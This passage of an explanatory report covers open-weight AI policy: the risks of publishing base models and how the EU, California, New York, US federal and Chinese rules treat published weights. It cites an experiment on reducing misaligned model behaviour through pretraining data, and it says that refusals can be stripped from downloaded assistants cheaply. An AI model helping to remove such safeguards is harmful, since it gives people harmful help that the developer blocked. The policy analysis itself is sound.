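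Base models may also reveal tendencies that come from pretraining. *The Open-Weight Problem* describes an experiment in which adding more documents about well-behaved AI to a model's pretraining text reduced its rate of misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%. A weaker effect remained after post-training. Without a base model, outsiders would struggle to tell whether a tendency in a commercial assistant came from pretraining or later training.

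Publishing a base model probably adds little risk if its post-trained version is already public. People who want harmful help can download a copy of the post-trained version with its refusals removed. That copy has most of the same knowledge and is easier to use than the base model because it follows instructions.

Publishing a base model adds more risk if the developer hasn't published the finished assistant, or if the developer removed dangerous knowledge after pretraining. The case for publishing base models also assumes that people can easily remove refusals from the finished assistant. If developers find a form of post-training that is hard to undo, the added risk could grow, because an attacker could avoid that training by starting from the base model. Filtering the pretraining data doesn't have this problem, because it protects both versions.

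### What the law requires

The main rules treat published weights in different ways.

| Rule | Which models | Treatment of published weights | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for systemic risk | General-purpose models, presumed to qualify above 10^25 training operations | Covered | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Covered | In force since January 2026 |
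| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier models | Covered | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| US testing framework | Closed American models with the most advanced cyber abilities | Exempt | Voluntary, since August 2026 |
| China's export catalogue | 23 listed AI technologies | Covered, with automatic licences for open-source releases | Draft of October 2026 |

The EU's AI Act exempts open-source general-purpose models from some paperwork unless they pose a systemic risk. Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, whether they host the models or publish the weights. According to Enterprise DNA, the EU's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026. A voluntary code of practice helps developers comply. Özcan and colleagues explain that, because open models are hard to monitor after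 release, the code emphasises safeguards before release, documentation and warnings to later users.

People who remove a model's refusals usually don't take on these duties. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, someone who modifies a model generally counts as its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and removing refusals takes far less than that.

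California's SB 53 makes no general exception for open weights, since its definition of deploying a model includes making it available for others to modify or copy. Developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company protects weights it has not released. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach, and neither law requires developers to get permission before publishing weights.

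Both states also require developers to report serious safety incidents. The states will probably learn less about open models this way, because developers don't receive logs from copies on other people's computers.

The US federal government has left open models out of its testing programme for now. An executive order in June 2026 led to a framework that lets companies voluntarily submit new models for government tests before release. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), the framework applies only to closed American models with the most advanced cyber abilities, although the government might review open models later if they make a breakthrough. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that officials were considering adding open models and told companies so on August 4.

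These details come from people who attended or knew about the meeting. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House had not published the framework by September 10, so outsiders can't check its exact wording.

China's draft export rules take the opposite approach. Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, report the commerce ministry as saying that the rules would cover a company that installs a restricted model on servers abroad, but not foreign customers who use the model through an app, a website or an API. Open-source releases would get automatic licences, approved almost as soon as a company applies. Technology that is already public would be exempt.

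The draft would ban exports that include technology for generating malicious code with AI and, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data. It would restrict but not ban exports of technology for AI-assisted discovery of software flaws. General models such as GLM-5.3 can also find software flaws, so whether the restriction would cover them depends largely on how the final catalogue defines this technology.

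Until China adopts the final catalogue, exporters must register before transferring any listed technology, as the ministry explains in ifeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). On October 22, an account linked to Chinese state television announced that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had completed this registration to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).
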